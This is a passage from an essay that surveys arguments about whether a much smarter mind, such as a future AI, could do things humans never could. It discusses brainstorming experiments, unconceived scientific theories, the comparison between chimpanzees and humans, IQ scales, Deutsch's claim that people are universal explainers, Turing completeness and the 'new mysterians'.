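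Often the students knew enough to produce the missing ideas. When they said they had run out, the researchers gave some of them general hints, such as looking for ways to provide more parking without building more spaces. Those students added an average of 3.4 ideas to the 8.2 they already had. Students who received specific examples added 1.3. Students who came back a week later mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas. Someone who wants examples of tasks beyond human reach might therefore do better to go through kinds of task one by one than to wait for an example to occur to them.

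Graduate students have done better. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. They averaged 26 distinct ideas, about twice as many as undergraduates had produced on other problems. In a second experiment, graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem where their training should not have helped. They scored about twice as high as the undergraduates on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, which Engelmann and Gettys thought might explain the difference. The scientists and novelists who have tried to imagine much smarter minds are probably closer to these graduate students than to the typical undergraduate.

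Gettys also urged sceptical researchers to repeat the work, since nearly all of it came from one laboratory. The work is further limited as evidence about a capability gap because the researchers built the full list by pooling the participants' answers. Every idea that one student missed was therefore one that another student had, and no experiment of this kind can include an idea that nobody could think of.

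The results can still help estimate how often people would find no examples. A student who thinks of two or three good parking ideas out of 25 has about a 10% chance of thinking of any particular one. Suppose there were 25 tasks that only a much smarter mind could do, and each was as easy to think of as a good parking idea. If the chances were independent, a person would miss all 25 only about 7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, finding no examples would lower the probability of a gap from 50% to about 7%. If each task had only a 1% chance of coming to mind, the person would miss all 25 about 78% of the time, and the probability of a gap would fall only to about 44%.

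So ordinary failures of memory can explain a short list of examples, but they don't easily explain an empty one. To explain an empty list, someone who believes in a gap needs to say why the tasks in it would be much harder to think of, or to confirm, than ways to park a car. One possible reason is that people lack the right concepts.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

Scientists have in many cases lacked a concept they needed, and Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) discusses several of them. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that it often wasn't, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their own evidence would have supported well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably also overlooking serious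 alternatives to their most fundamental theories.

One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass the parent's traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not seriously consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. Darwin already had the facts that this idea would explain.

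Stanford's cases go further than the parking studies, because whole communities of experts missed these theories, often for decades. They make it more believable that people would probably miss a real gap, at least over one lifetime. But Stanford can only cite theories that people eventually thought of, as the sceptic can fairly point out.

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach replies to Stanford differently in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011). He argues that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent. Most of the theories that scientists later abandoned come from earlier periods, when far fewer people were looking for alternatives. The best theories of recent decades have been much more stable, even though far more scientists have had the chance to overturn them. Stanford has answered that modern science's heavy dependence on grants and peer review may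 discourage unorthodox ideas, so having more scientists may not lead to a wider variety of ideas.

If Fahrbach is right, people are now unlikely to be missing a better alternative to, say, the theory that matter is made of atoms. That would give the sceptic some support, but it would not settle what a smarter mind could do. Chemists can be right about atoms and still have thought of only a tiny fraction of what one could build from them.

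### Goals that people can name anyway

The strongest evidence that people would miss a real gap concerns methods and concepts. But people often have goals they don't know how to reach. They wanted to fly, for example, long before anyone understood how a wing works. A mind that was much better at finding methods should find some for goals people already have. If the gap is large, there should therefore be things that people have long wanted to do and have not managed.

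People may still recognise some results of a smarter mind's work without understanding the work itself. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine. They might see superconducting cables and realise that they carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. He also quotes Bostrom, who thought it fairly predictable that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom could describe that outcome without being able to design the spacecraft.

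People have many goals they have not reached. For thousands of years they have wanted to stop ageing, and they would also like to predict earthquakes. These unmet goals are at best weak evidence of a gap between humans and a much smarter mind, because people may still reach them on their own.

The sceptic would have stronger evidence if people had achieved nearly everything they wanted, or if the laws of physics clearly ruled out the rest. A large gap would then be hard to believe in, because the smarter mind would have to be far better than people at almost everything except the things people already want done.

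## What does imagining a mind three times as intelligent show?

Some people try to judge what a much smarter mind could do by imagining someone three times as intelligent as a typical human. They picture someone who reads faster, forgets less and makes fewer mistakes, but they cannot think of any new kind of task for this person. They conclude that a much smarter mind could do little that humans cannot.

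Others reverse the experiment by imagining a mind a third as intelligent as a human and asking whether it could have listed the things that humans do. It could hardly have thought of calculus or contract law, so they conclude that humans' list of tasks for a smarter mind is worthless as evidence.

People mostly make these arguments in conversation, and neither has a standard published form. The online essay *Are human brains universal?* comes close to the upward version. Its author imagines an AI that can follow many trains of thought at once and has a larger working memory, the small store of what a mind is currently thinking about. The author accepts that this AI might grasp abstractions too large for a human brain and soon solve problems that would take human mathematicians centuries, but says the difference still "doesn't feel as large as the chimp to human gap", because the AI seems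 mainly to do things faster.

### Why an imagined genius is mostly fast

An imagined mind can have only the ideas that the person imagining it supplies. Novelists who write about brilliant detectives have the same problem. A novelist can spend a month working out a deduction that the detective makes over breakfast, so the detective can seem much quicker. But the detective cannot make a deduction that the novelist couldn't work out.

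Someone who imagines a mind three times as intelligent will therefore mostly imagine a faster one. They would do this whether or not such a mind could do new things, so what they imagine is very weak evidence that it couldn't.

A forum thread, *Another level beyond the human mind?*, reports a related argument from a book that if a higher level of thought were possible, people would be aware of gaps in their thinking, and that there are no such gaps. But a mind might not notice what it lacks. For example, people don't see a dark patch where ultraviolet light would be, and learned about ultraviolet from its effects on chemicals.

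### Looking down instead of up

The downward version avoids the novelist's problem, because whoever imagines the lesser mind already knows what the greater one can do. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2018), applies this kind of argument to facts. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine aliens who are to us as we are to the honeybee and could name facts that no human mind could represent. Hofweber thinks it doesn't matter whether the aliens exist, because the facts would be there anyway.

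Hofweber separates these facts from others that we cannot state only because they are too long. Nobody will ever state the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth, because there are about 10^24 grains. But anyone could state the distance between two of them, so a person with unlimited time and memory could state them all. Hofweber is interested in facts that we could not state even with unlimited time and memory, and he suggests a test for them. An alien that knew such a fact and spoke our language perfectly would still be unable to tell us what it was.

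In *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (2017), Hofweber replaces the bee with a squirrel. The squirrel might live on a window sill of the Athens unemployment office, surrounded by facts about the crisis, and be unable to represent any of them. Hofweber says we shouldn't count on humans having "got lucky" with brains just large enough to represent everything, so that a creature with a brain the size of a truck could do no better. But in the longer paper he argues that these arguments share an assumption that may well be false, and that if it is, humans may be able to represent every fact.

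The philosopher Thomas Nagel had earlier made the comparison with people instead of animals. According to Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot grasp some truths that other adults can. He then imagines people as far above him as he is above that group, who might grasp truths that he never could. Edward objects that this only explains why it seems so natural to think some truths are beyond us. Philosophers who think people could conceive of everything already know their view sounds odd, so Nagel would have to answer their reasons for holding it, and Edward doesn't think he does.

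The downward version supports the modest conclusion that missing examples do not rule out a capability gap, since a lesser mind would fail to list what a greater one can do. But like Conitzer's stories about ants, it starts with two minds already known to differ greatly in ability, so it can't show whether such a gap exists above humans.

A less intelligent mind can also sometimes know that a smarter one understands more than it does, without being able to say what. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Lockhart's problem* (2014) mentions a five-year-old who knows that an adult understands things she can't. She has good evidence, because she lives with adults and can watch them read the newspaper. If she had only met other five-year-olds, she would have had to guess.

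### Three times what?

Both versions of the experiment depend on the phrase "three times as intelligent". Most people would probably think first of IQ. An IQ score is a person's rank among people of about the same age, converted into a number, and not an amount of intelligence. The average is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of people.

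An IQ of 300, three times the average, would be 13.3 standard deviations above it. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 10^40 would reach 300, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so "IQ 300" describes nobody. A third of the average is 33, which is only 4.4 standard deviations below it, and some people with severe intellectual disabilities score that low. The step up is three times as big as the step down, although both are supposed to be a factor of three.

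This happens because ratios between IQ scores are not meaningful. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), written for a test publisher, explains that the 10 points between 80 and 90 represent the same difference as those between 110 and 120, but that someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as someone with an IQ of 70. Likewise, a day at 30 degrees Celsius is not three times as hot as a day at 10 degrees.

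Ratios did mean something in the earliest IQ scores, which were calculated by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical fifteen-year-old would have scored 300. But she could only have done what ordinary teenagers do, so her score would not show any ability beyond human reach.

There are other quantities that we can sensibly multiply by three, but they describe very different minds.

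| Quantity | A third of a typical adult | Three times a typical adult |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | Needs three days for a day's work | Does a year's work in four months |
| Working memory | Holds about 2 items | Holds 15 to 21 items |
| Neurons in the brain | A chimpanzee | An African elephant |
| Number of minds | One person working part-time | Three people |

A mind three times as fast as a human's would be useful but not very strange. Albert Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about general relativity to the finished theory, so at three times his speed he would have needed less than three years. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence with a mind that invents the theory within an hour of first thinking about the problem. That mind would be about 70,000 times as fast as Einstein.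 Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that machines could reach speeds of that order.

People who imagine a mind three times as fast are considering a tiny part of the range of possible speeds. But any advantage that comes only from speed disappears when there is no deadline.

Three times the working memory might do more to change which tasks are possible. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, says that adults can hold perhaps five or seven items in working memory. With more room, they could follow more deeply nested sentences and keep track of more things at once. People learned to fly helicopters, for example, but never managed to fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until computers could handle most of the control. Wolfram thinks a quadcopter gave the pilot too many things to control. Pen and paper would not have helped, because the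 pilot would have had to adjust the controls faster than anyone can calculate by hand.

Edward describes a child who knows how to play chess but cannot understand how a player could force checkmate in four moves. Two players explain it and demonstrate it on the board, using only concepts the child already has, such as a king and a move, but the child never manages to follow the details. Edward doesn't say what the child lacks, but a large enough working memory seems a plausible guess. Adults could be in the same position with much longer explanations, unless writing the steps down is enough to make them universal learners.

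Wolfram also expects that a bigger brain could use more concepts. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and a bigger brain might use millions. Artificial neural networks can already form millions of internal categories, most of which have no name in any human language. He thinks a bigger brain could probably reach higher levels of abstraction too. In his experience, though, most abstract ideas do not seem very different in structure from simpler ones once he has understood them. One exception was his discovery that very simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, which changed how he thought about many things.

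Wolfram also thinks that some processes have no shortcut, so the only general way to learn how they end is to work through every step. A bigger brain could not find a shortcut either. If he is right, more working memory would add new abilities, but many of them would probably resemble abilities that people already have.

Brain size is easier to test, because an animal with three times as many neurons as a human already exists. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, compared with an average of 86 billion in a human brain. The elephant's brain is also about three times as heavy. But 97.5% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning, has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many as the human cortex. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical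 Evolution in Mammals*, elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and at recognising themselves in a mirror.

Someone who knew only the total number of neurons would have predicted the opposite. A brain three times as large as ours might do remarkable things if the extra neurons were in the right places, but then size would not explain the difference.

Three copies of one person would be the least impressive of these minds. They could share the work, but any group of three people can already do that.

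### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a better unit would not solve this problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Someone could choose a set of weights and calculate that a mind has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally reasonable weights could give a very different number.

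Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that IQ tests would tell us much about other kinds of mind. In humans, skill at the puzzles in these tests may go along with other abilities. But language models can score above the human average, and that alone doesn't show that they match human abilities in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with some abilities far beyond any human's and surprising failures at things people find easy. They think this is much more likely than an AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.

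If they are right, there is no fact about what a mind three times as intelligent as ours would be like, and neither version of the experiment can rely on the number. There could still be a capability gap, because a gap consists of the tasks that one mind can do and another can't, whatever their scores. If one mind could do everything another could and more, it would never score lower, however the abilities were weighted. A mind with uneven abilities could also do things that people never will. For example, it might be very bad at folding laundry but able to prove theorems that no human could.

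### Chimpanzees and humans

Comparing chimpanzees with humans is the closest thing to a real test of the downward version. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, about a third of the human number. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page on their book's website, that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger. Chimpanzees cannot give vaccines or space travel as examples of what a larger-brained ape might do. People who expect a large gap add that if tripling the brain made so much difference once, something similar might happen again.

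That assumes the larger brain made the difference. *Superintelligence 8*, part of the same reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this. Davis pointed out that brains had already grown by much more before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees do not control the lions and leopards that live alongside them and quite often kill them. If greater intelligence usually led to control, we might have expected to see cases besides our own.

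Large differences in ability may not need large differences in brains either. Human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with those of other species. But *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses data that Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected, and says that in many fields computers took decades to get from the level of a mediocre human to that of the best. So we cannot work out how much more a mind could do just from how much bigger its brain is.

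In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues instead that the human advantage comes mainly from gaining two abilities where there had been none, which he describes as going from zero to one. Humans acquired symbolic language, which lets them represent complicated ideas and pass them on. They also began to improve on the tools of earlier generations, which no other animal does.

According to Vinding, nobody can take these steps again. Astronomers already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a smarter mind could improve the predictions only a little. Biologists have already worked out the basics of evolution. Future minds may add a great deal to human knowledge, but he thinks their additions will probably matter less than going from no science to the science we have.

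Vinding also points out that most of the leap happened long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Early humans could presumably have learned physics, but nobody could teach it to them. When people compare a chimpanzee with an astronaut, they are therefore mostly comparing it with thousands of years of other people's work. On this view, a chimpanzee with a somewhat better brain but no culture would still not have achieved much.

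He thinks people can already understand a lot about minds beyond their own, which chimpanzees cannot do. He quotes Ramez Naam, who imagines that our descendants have turned the whole solar system into a computer. We can still use physics to calculate the most computing it could do and how long messages would take to cross it. This is true, but these limits don't tell us most of what we would want to know, such as what our descendants would use the computer for.

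*How Smart Are Humans?*, which its author labels as free speculation, suggests that people may be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates but also have an inborn ability to use complex language, which other species lack. Language lets each generation build on what the last one learned, so it would give even an otherwise ordinary ape a huge advantage. The author would not be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. If this is right, AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

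The figure of 1.5 is no better defined than the figure of three, but the suggestion does not depend on it. Rockets are poor evidence of how intelligent a single human is, because humans without language could not build them either.

It is hard to test how intelligent such humans would be. The essay's author mentions Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. At 14, her estimated mental age was between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse and had very little stimulation of any kind, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to the lack of language.

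### Could there be another step?

Vinding gives a good reason not to expect a second invention of language. But there might be another step that matters as much, even though nobody can take the old ones again. If his only reason for doubting this were that nobody can name such a step, he would be relying on the argument from missing examples.

In an online discussion of whether there is anything above human intelligence, one person asked which part of the argument that there isn't could not have been made by a chimpanzee looking at an ant. The chimpanzee could have said that it learned from its mother how to crack nuts with a stone, which no ant can do. It could have added that learning to use tools for the first time can happen only once, and concluded that nothing would ever be as far above chimpanzees as they are above ants. It would have been right about the tools, but it would not have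 foreseen language, which real chimpanzees lack and would need to make this argument.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Vinding's steps must have been the last. It doesn't show that another step will follow, since the chimpanzee would have been right if evolution had stopped there.

Some people have suggested what another step might be. In the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, one reader argued that if humans got ahead by passing on knowledge, AI should get much further ahead, because it could copy minds directly. Teachers struggle to bring a student up to the level of an exceptional expert, but a copy of an AI would start with everything the original knew. Two AIs might also be able to merge, which would avoid the misunderstandings that occur when people put their thoughts into words.

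People cannot copy an expert at all, so by Vinding's own standard, being able to do so looks like another step from zero to one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* is more tentative. It argues that humans pass on knowledge and chimpanzees barely do, whereas AI would be improving on something humans already do well. It also acknowledges that this view may only reflect a failure to see what a much better version would be like.

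Copying may not enable anything that people could never do, since a large enough profession might eventually match a thousand copies of the best living chemist. Merging is more likely to, because some ideas may occur only to a mind that understands six subjects at once, and six specialists in a meeting are a poor substitute for such a mind. But nobody knows whether there are many such ideas, or whether one person with a long enough life could learn all six subjects.

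*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that AI could be copied, restored from backups and run at higher speeds, and that these advantages would be enough to give unchecked AI systems most of the power on Earth. It questions only whether the systems would also be incomprehensibly intelligent. So someone can believe that AI would be far more powerful than people without believing that it could do anything people could never do.

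The same reader also argued that humans are probably "as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world", because if our ancestors had been clever enough to build a civilisation much earlier, they would have done it then. The first animals to crawl onto land were presumably bad at walking, and the first species to build cities may likewise be bad at thinking. This argument is a better reason to expect that minds can be smarter than ours than the three-times experiment is, because it doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine.

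However, the argument is weaker if Vinding is right about culture. Our species appeared about 200,000 years ago but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. If people had good enough brains for most of that time and lacked only the culture, the date of the first cities is weak evidence of how close their brains were to the minimum. The argument also doesn't show how much room there is, or whether a mind that used it would do new things or only do the old ones better.

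## Have human minds already reached a ceiling?

People might also lack examples because none exist. A good argument that nothing is beyond human reach would make a capability gap very unlikely, even before anyone looked for examples. The best-known argument of this kind is that humans are universal learners, so a smarter mind could only be faster or have more memory. Several philosophers argue instead that every kind of mind, including ours, has truths it can never grasp. Both sides also appeal to evolution.

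### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

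Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of either would help, he thinks Rees must believe that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers that no better than believing in the supernatural, and in his view we might as well have kept the Greek myth that winter comes because Persephone returns to the underworld.

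In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can make up for both.

The comparison with the supernatural is the weakest part of this argument. If a smarter mind could explain something that we can't, then an explanation exists, even if we can't reach it. Chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. The science writer John Horgan makes a related reply in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He thinks Rees's view is the more scientific, because natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black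 holes.

Deutsch has since made the point more modestly, telling the podcaster Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, that there could be "a brick wall somewhere" in the world of ideas and that we can't know there isn't. He objects that people who predict a wall can't explain why it should be in one place and not another. This is a fair reason not to believe in any particular wall. But the claim that there is no wall anywhere is also a prediction, about every idea that anyone will ever need, so it needs an explanation too.

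DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on an AI forum, defends a version of the argument that relies less on physics. DragonGod thinks that humans with pen and paper, unlike chimpanzees, could eventually learn any real-world subject that another mind could, because they can write down ideas too big to hold in mind at once. "Humans" here means all of civilisation, which has until the end of the universe but isn't allowed to build a human-level AI to help.

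A supporter asked doubters whether they would really fail to understand a single theorem by Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, if they devoted their lives to it with every need met and experts always on hand. Many people of fairly ordinary ability might well succeed, but they would be learning something that a human had already worked out.

DragonGod also doubts that there are problems people couldn't even describe, because human languages seem able to express anything. But a notation can seem complete to all its users and still leave something out. People who use only whole numbers can write a number as large as they like but can't write a half, and if they had never thought of fractions, they wouldn't notice the omission.

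### What Turing completeness establishes

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other whose rules were written on its tape. A system is Turing complete if it could do the same, given unlimited time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time is Turing complete, because each step only involves looking up a rule, writing a symbol and moving along.

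So if a superintelligence is a program on an ordinary computer, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking by hand. Deutsch argues that the same would be true of other kinds of mind. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that a computer could in principle imitate anything the laws of physics require objects to do, in as much detail as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could imitate them.

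The limits of computation restrict how different a smarter mind could be. Turing proved, for example, that no program can work out for every program whether it will ever stop, so a superintelligence couldn't either. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) describes imaginary machines that consult an "oracle", which answers such questions instantly. These machines could do things that no Turing machine could do in any amount of time, but nobody knows how to build one.

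The argument's weakness is that a person might need an absurd amount of time. Suppose that a superintelligence performs 10^15 basic steps a second and a person performs one. The person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the superintelligence's thinking, and about 200 times the age of the universe to work through a day of it.

Deutsch thinks technology would make up the difference, since the person could use a computer instead of a pencil. But then the person has only switched on a superintelligence. DragonGod avoids this problem by ruling out human-level AI, but that also rules out the tool that would have provided most of the time savings.

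Some computations are impractical even for very fast ordinary computers. The most direct method of simulating any quantum computer with 300 qubits, the quantum version of bits, keeps track of 2^300 numbers. That is about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This shows that two machines can have the same abilities in theory and very different ones in practice. It is not an example of a task beyond human reach, though, because people can build quantum computers.

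Real brains and computers also have limited memory. Deutsch accepts this, and told Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that his own computer only approximates a universal machine. He thinks this makes no difference as long as the job fits in the available memory. In the online discussion of his book, one critic objected that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can consider, and someone else replied that we can make more memory whenever we need it. More paper helps people who have run out of room for notes, but it helps much less if they would have to see two hundred things at once to notice what connects them.

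### Ants, IQ and following instructions

With unlimited time and memory, an ant's brain would probably be Turing complete too, but nobody concludes that an ant could learn geometry. Turing completeness is a low standard that even the card game Magic: The Gathering meets. DragonGod answers that universal learning depends on the brain's software, not its hardware. That is reasonable, but then Turing completeness doesn't show that the human way of learning could arrive at every idea that any other way could, and someone would have to show this separately.

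Deutsch also distinguishes running a program from writing one. He told Walker that a universal machine can run any program but has almost no knowledge built in, so the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. He claims that people can always create that knowledge. He gives reasons for this claim, but no proof like the one Turing gave for machines.

Another critic of DragonGod asked whether someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 is a universal learner. If universality is all or nothing, at some point a few more IQ points must turn a person who could never learn quantum physics into one who could learn anything. If it comes in degrees, a mind smarter than ours could have more of it.

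Simple computers show that a sharp threshold in ability is possible. A machine whose only memory is a single counter, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero, cannot do everything that an ordinary computer can. A machine with two counters can, if its input is suitably coded and it has enough time. Adding a third counter saves time but makes no new computation possible. Human minds could likewise have passed a threshold beyond which greater intelligence saves time but makes nothing new possible.

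However, ability seems to vary gradually from person to person, with no obvious jump at any score. It would also be quite a coincidence if the threshold fell within the human range or just below it. Supporters reply that people began building civilisations soon after they crossed the threshold, so we should expect to be near it. They add that some brains may fall short because something has gone wrong with them, just as a broken laptop is poor evidence of what computers can do. Most of these claims are uncertain because, as far as I know, nobody has tested how many adults of below-average IQ could learn quantum physics with fifty years of patient tuition.

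People can also follow every step of a calculation without understanding it. In the discussion of Deutsch's book, one person said that in kindergarten he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic, the true-or-false algebra behind computer chips, without any idea why he was applying them. If he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again. He expected that gradual improvements to his brain would eventually let him understand anything, but not that his improved self could explain it all to his present one. Such improvements would help people understand a superintelligence mainly by turning them into something like one.

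Discovering an idea is usually harder than understanding it. One participant in the forum debate imagined a person with eternal youth, unlimited resources and a copy of everything humans know. The person has to escape from a simulated world, a task a far smarter mind would find easy, and can summon only helpers who are no smarter than they are. Someone replied that they would have as many children as possible and found a society. That might work, but partly because some of the children could be smarter than their parents, which would get around the limit on helpers' intelligence.

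Turing completeness therefore doesn't rule out methods that people could never discover, or methods they could carry out by rote but never understand.

### Minds with built-in limits

Some philosophers think that human minds certainly have limits of this kind. Nagel's comparison with people who have a permanent mental age of nine belongs to this tradition. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) summarises and criticises the views of several other philosophers in it, whom opponents call the "new mysterians".

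Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can think about, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they never will. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and Chomsky regards it as a truism that human minds have limits too, since humans are also animals.

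Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's inability to ever grasp some property or theory, given the ways it can form concepts. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He argues that nobody can explain consciousness this way, because conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in the sense this method requires. He thinks the true explanation would still be a natural one, and that a differently built mind might find it easy.

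McGinn offers the sceptic an example. If he is right, people will never explain consciousness, but another mind might. However, nobody can confirm the example, for the same reason that nobody can confirm that a famous unsolved problem will stay unsolved.

Fodor's conclusion does not seem to follow, because a mind with a fixed structure may have no fixed list of possible thoughts. A universal Turing machine, for example, has a small, fixed table of rules but can run any program. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, while people are more like universal computers. If Fodor is right, his argument also applies to a superintelligence, and people may be able to have thoughts that it cannot.

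Daniel Dennett replies that the mysterians defeat themselves by naming their mysteries. If you state a question and declare it unanswerable, he writes, "you set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong", because people can now investigate it. Boudry and colleagues add that to be sure the human mind can't understand consciousness, McGinn would need to know a lot about both, but on his own theory nobody can know that much about consciousness. They think Uriah Kriegel's version is more consistent, because Kriegel says he doesn't even know why consciousness baffles us.

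This is a good reply to McGinn's certainty, but a weaker one to someone who thinks only that some subjects are probably closed to us, without claiming to know which. It also supports the sceptic's case less than it might seem to. If people can make progress on any question they can state, the subjects that stay closed will mostly be ones nobody has managed to ask about, and those would never appear on a list of examples.

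### Getting a theory right and finding it intuitive

Boudry and colleagues think the mysterians confuse being unable to develop a correct theory with being unable to grasp one intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one. They can also accept a proof that is too long for anyone to read. McGinn claims that the correct theory of consciousness is beyond us, but some of his evidence is only that thinking about the subject bewilders us.

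Quantum mechanics also confuses people. Horgan, like Conitzer, takes that as a sign that people are near the limits of their understanding, but the theory's predictions are extremely accurate, and physicists have used it to develop lasers and semiconductors.

A lack of intuition could still matter a great deal for discovery. Boudry and colleagues point out that experts in quantum physics often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it, while beginners can only trust the mathematics. Experts need years of practice to reach that point. A mind that could imagine quantum states as easily as we imagine apples might come up with theories that would take people centuries to find, or that they would never think of.

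Boudry and colleagues are more optimistic because people keep finding ways to extend their minds. Instruments turn X-rays and ultraviolet light into something we can see. Computers run climate models that no scientist could work through unaided. People also pool their understanding. Physicists as a group understand the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist knows every detail. Because people can combine these aids and invent new ones, Boudry and colleagues see no fixed limit. They ask the mysterians to show that no possible combination would help.

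They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans, having evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. This is some of the best evidence for universality, because it shows how far people can get beyond anything their brains evolved to do. But we can only give examples of predictions that failed. If the aliens had correctly predicted that humans would never form some other concept, we could not give that concept as an example.

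Boudry and colleagues expect human progress to become gradually harder rather than stop abruptly. The physicist Max Planck similarly thought that every advance in science makes the next one harder. If they are right, there may be no point at which people have to stop. But a mind that slowed down less could still get much further than people in any realistic amount of time.

### Questions that nobody can ask

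Wolpert doubts that tools can help this much. He suggests that tools have extended abilities people already had, and that it isn't clear they have added any wholly new ones. His main comparison is with a paramecium, a single-celled creature that finds its way by sensing chemicals in the water. It can't answer questions about physics, and it doesn't even have the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require other ideas, just as basic, that humans can never have.

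Wolpert finds a possible sign of such a limit in mathematics. Every statement and every proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, which is also the form of human language. He thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the form people use to talk to each other could also capture all of reality. An ant that described the universe in scent trails might likewise believe that they captured all of it. He wonders what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or had several dimensions instead of running in a line.

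Symbols are more flexible than scent trails, though. Everything a digital computer does, including every thought of an AI running on one, can be written as a finite string of symbols. If finite strings can't capture reality, such an AI would face the same limit as people. Wolpert's point about missing ideas would still apply to it, since two minds that use the same symbols can have very different ideas.

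Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. As far as anyone can tell, every other species on Earth lacks the mental abilities needed to understand reality fully. Under Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for predicting the next case from past ones, if all *n* cases so far have had some property, the chance that the next will have it is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With a billion other species, the chance that humans lack those abilities too is about 99.9999999%. Wolpert admits that this is crude. The same calculation would also make it almost certain that humans can't write, since no other species can.

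He expects some readers to object that ideas nobody can conceive of are like ghosts, which nobody can disprove and nobody need worry about. He answers that such ideas could have visible consequences. For example, a mind with the right concepts might be able to predict events that seem random to us. He also thinks we may one day get evidence, because AI systems or genetically altered descendants will probably be able to conceive of more than we can. He expects them within 50 to 100 years, and suggests that we "simply ask our question of them". We might not understand their explanation, but we could still check whether their predictions came true.

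### Did evolution stop at our level?

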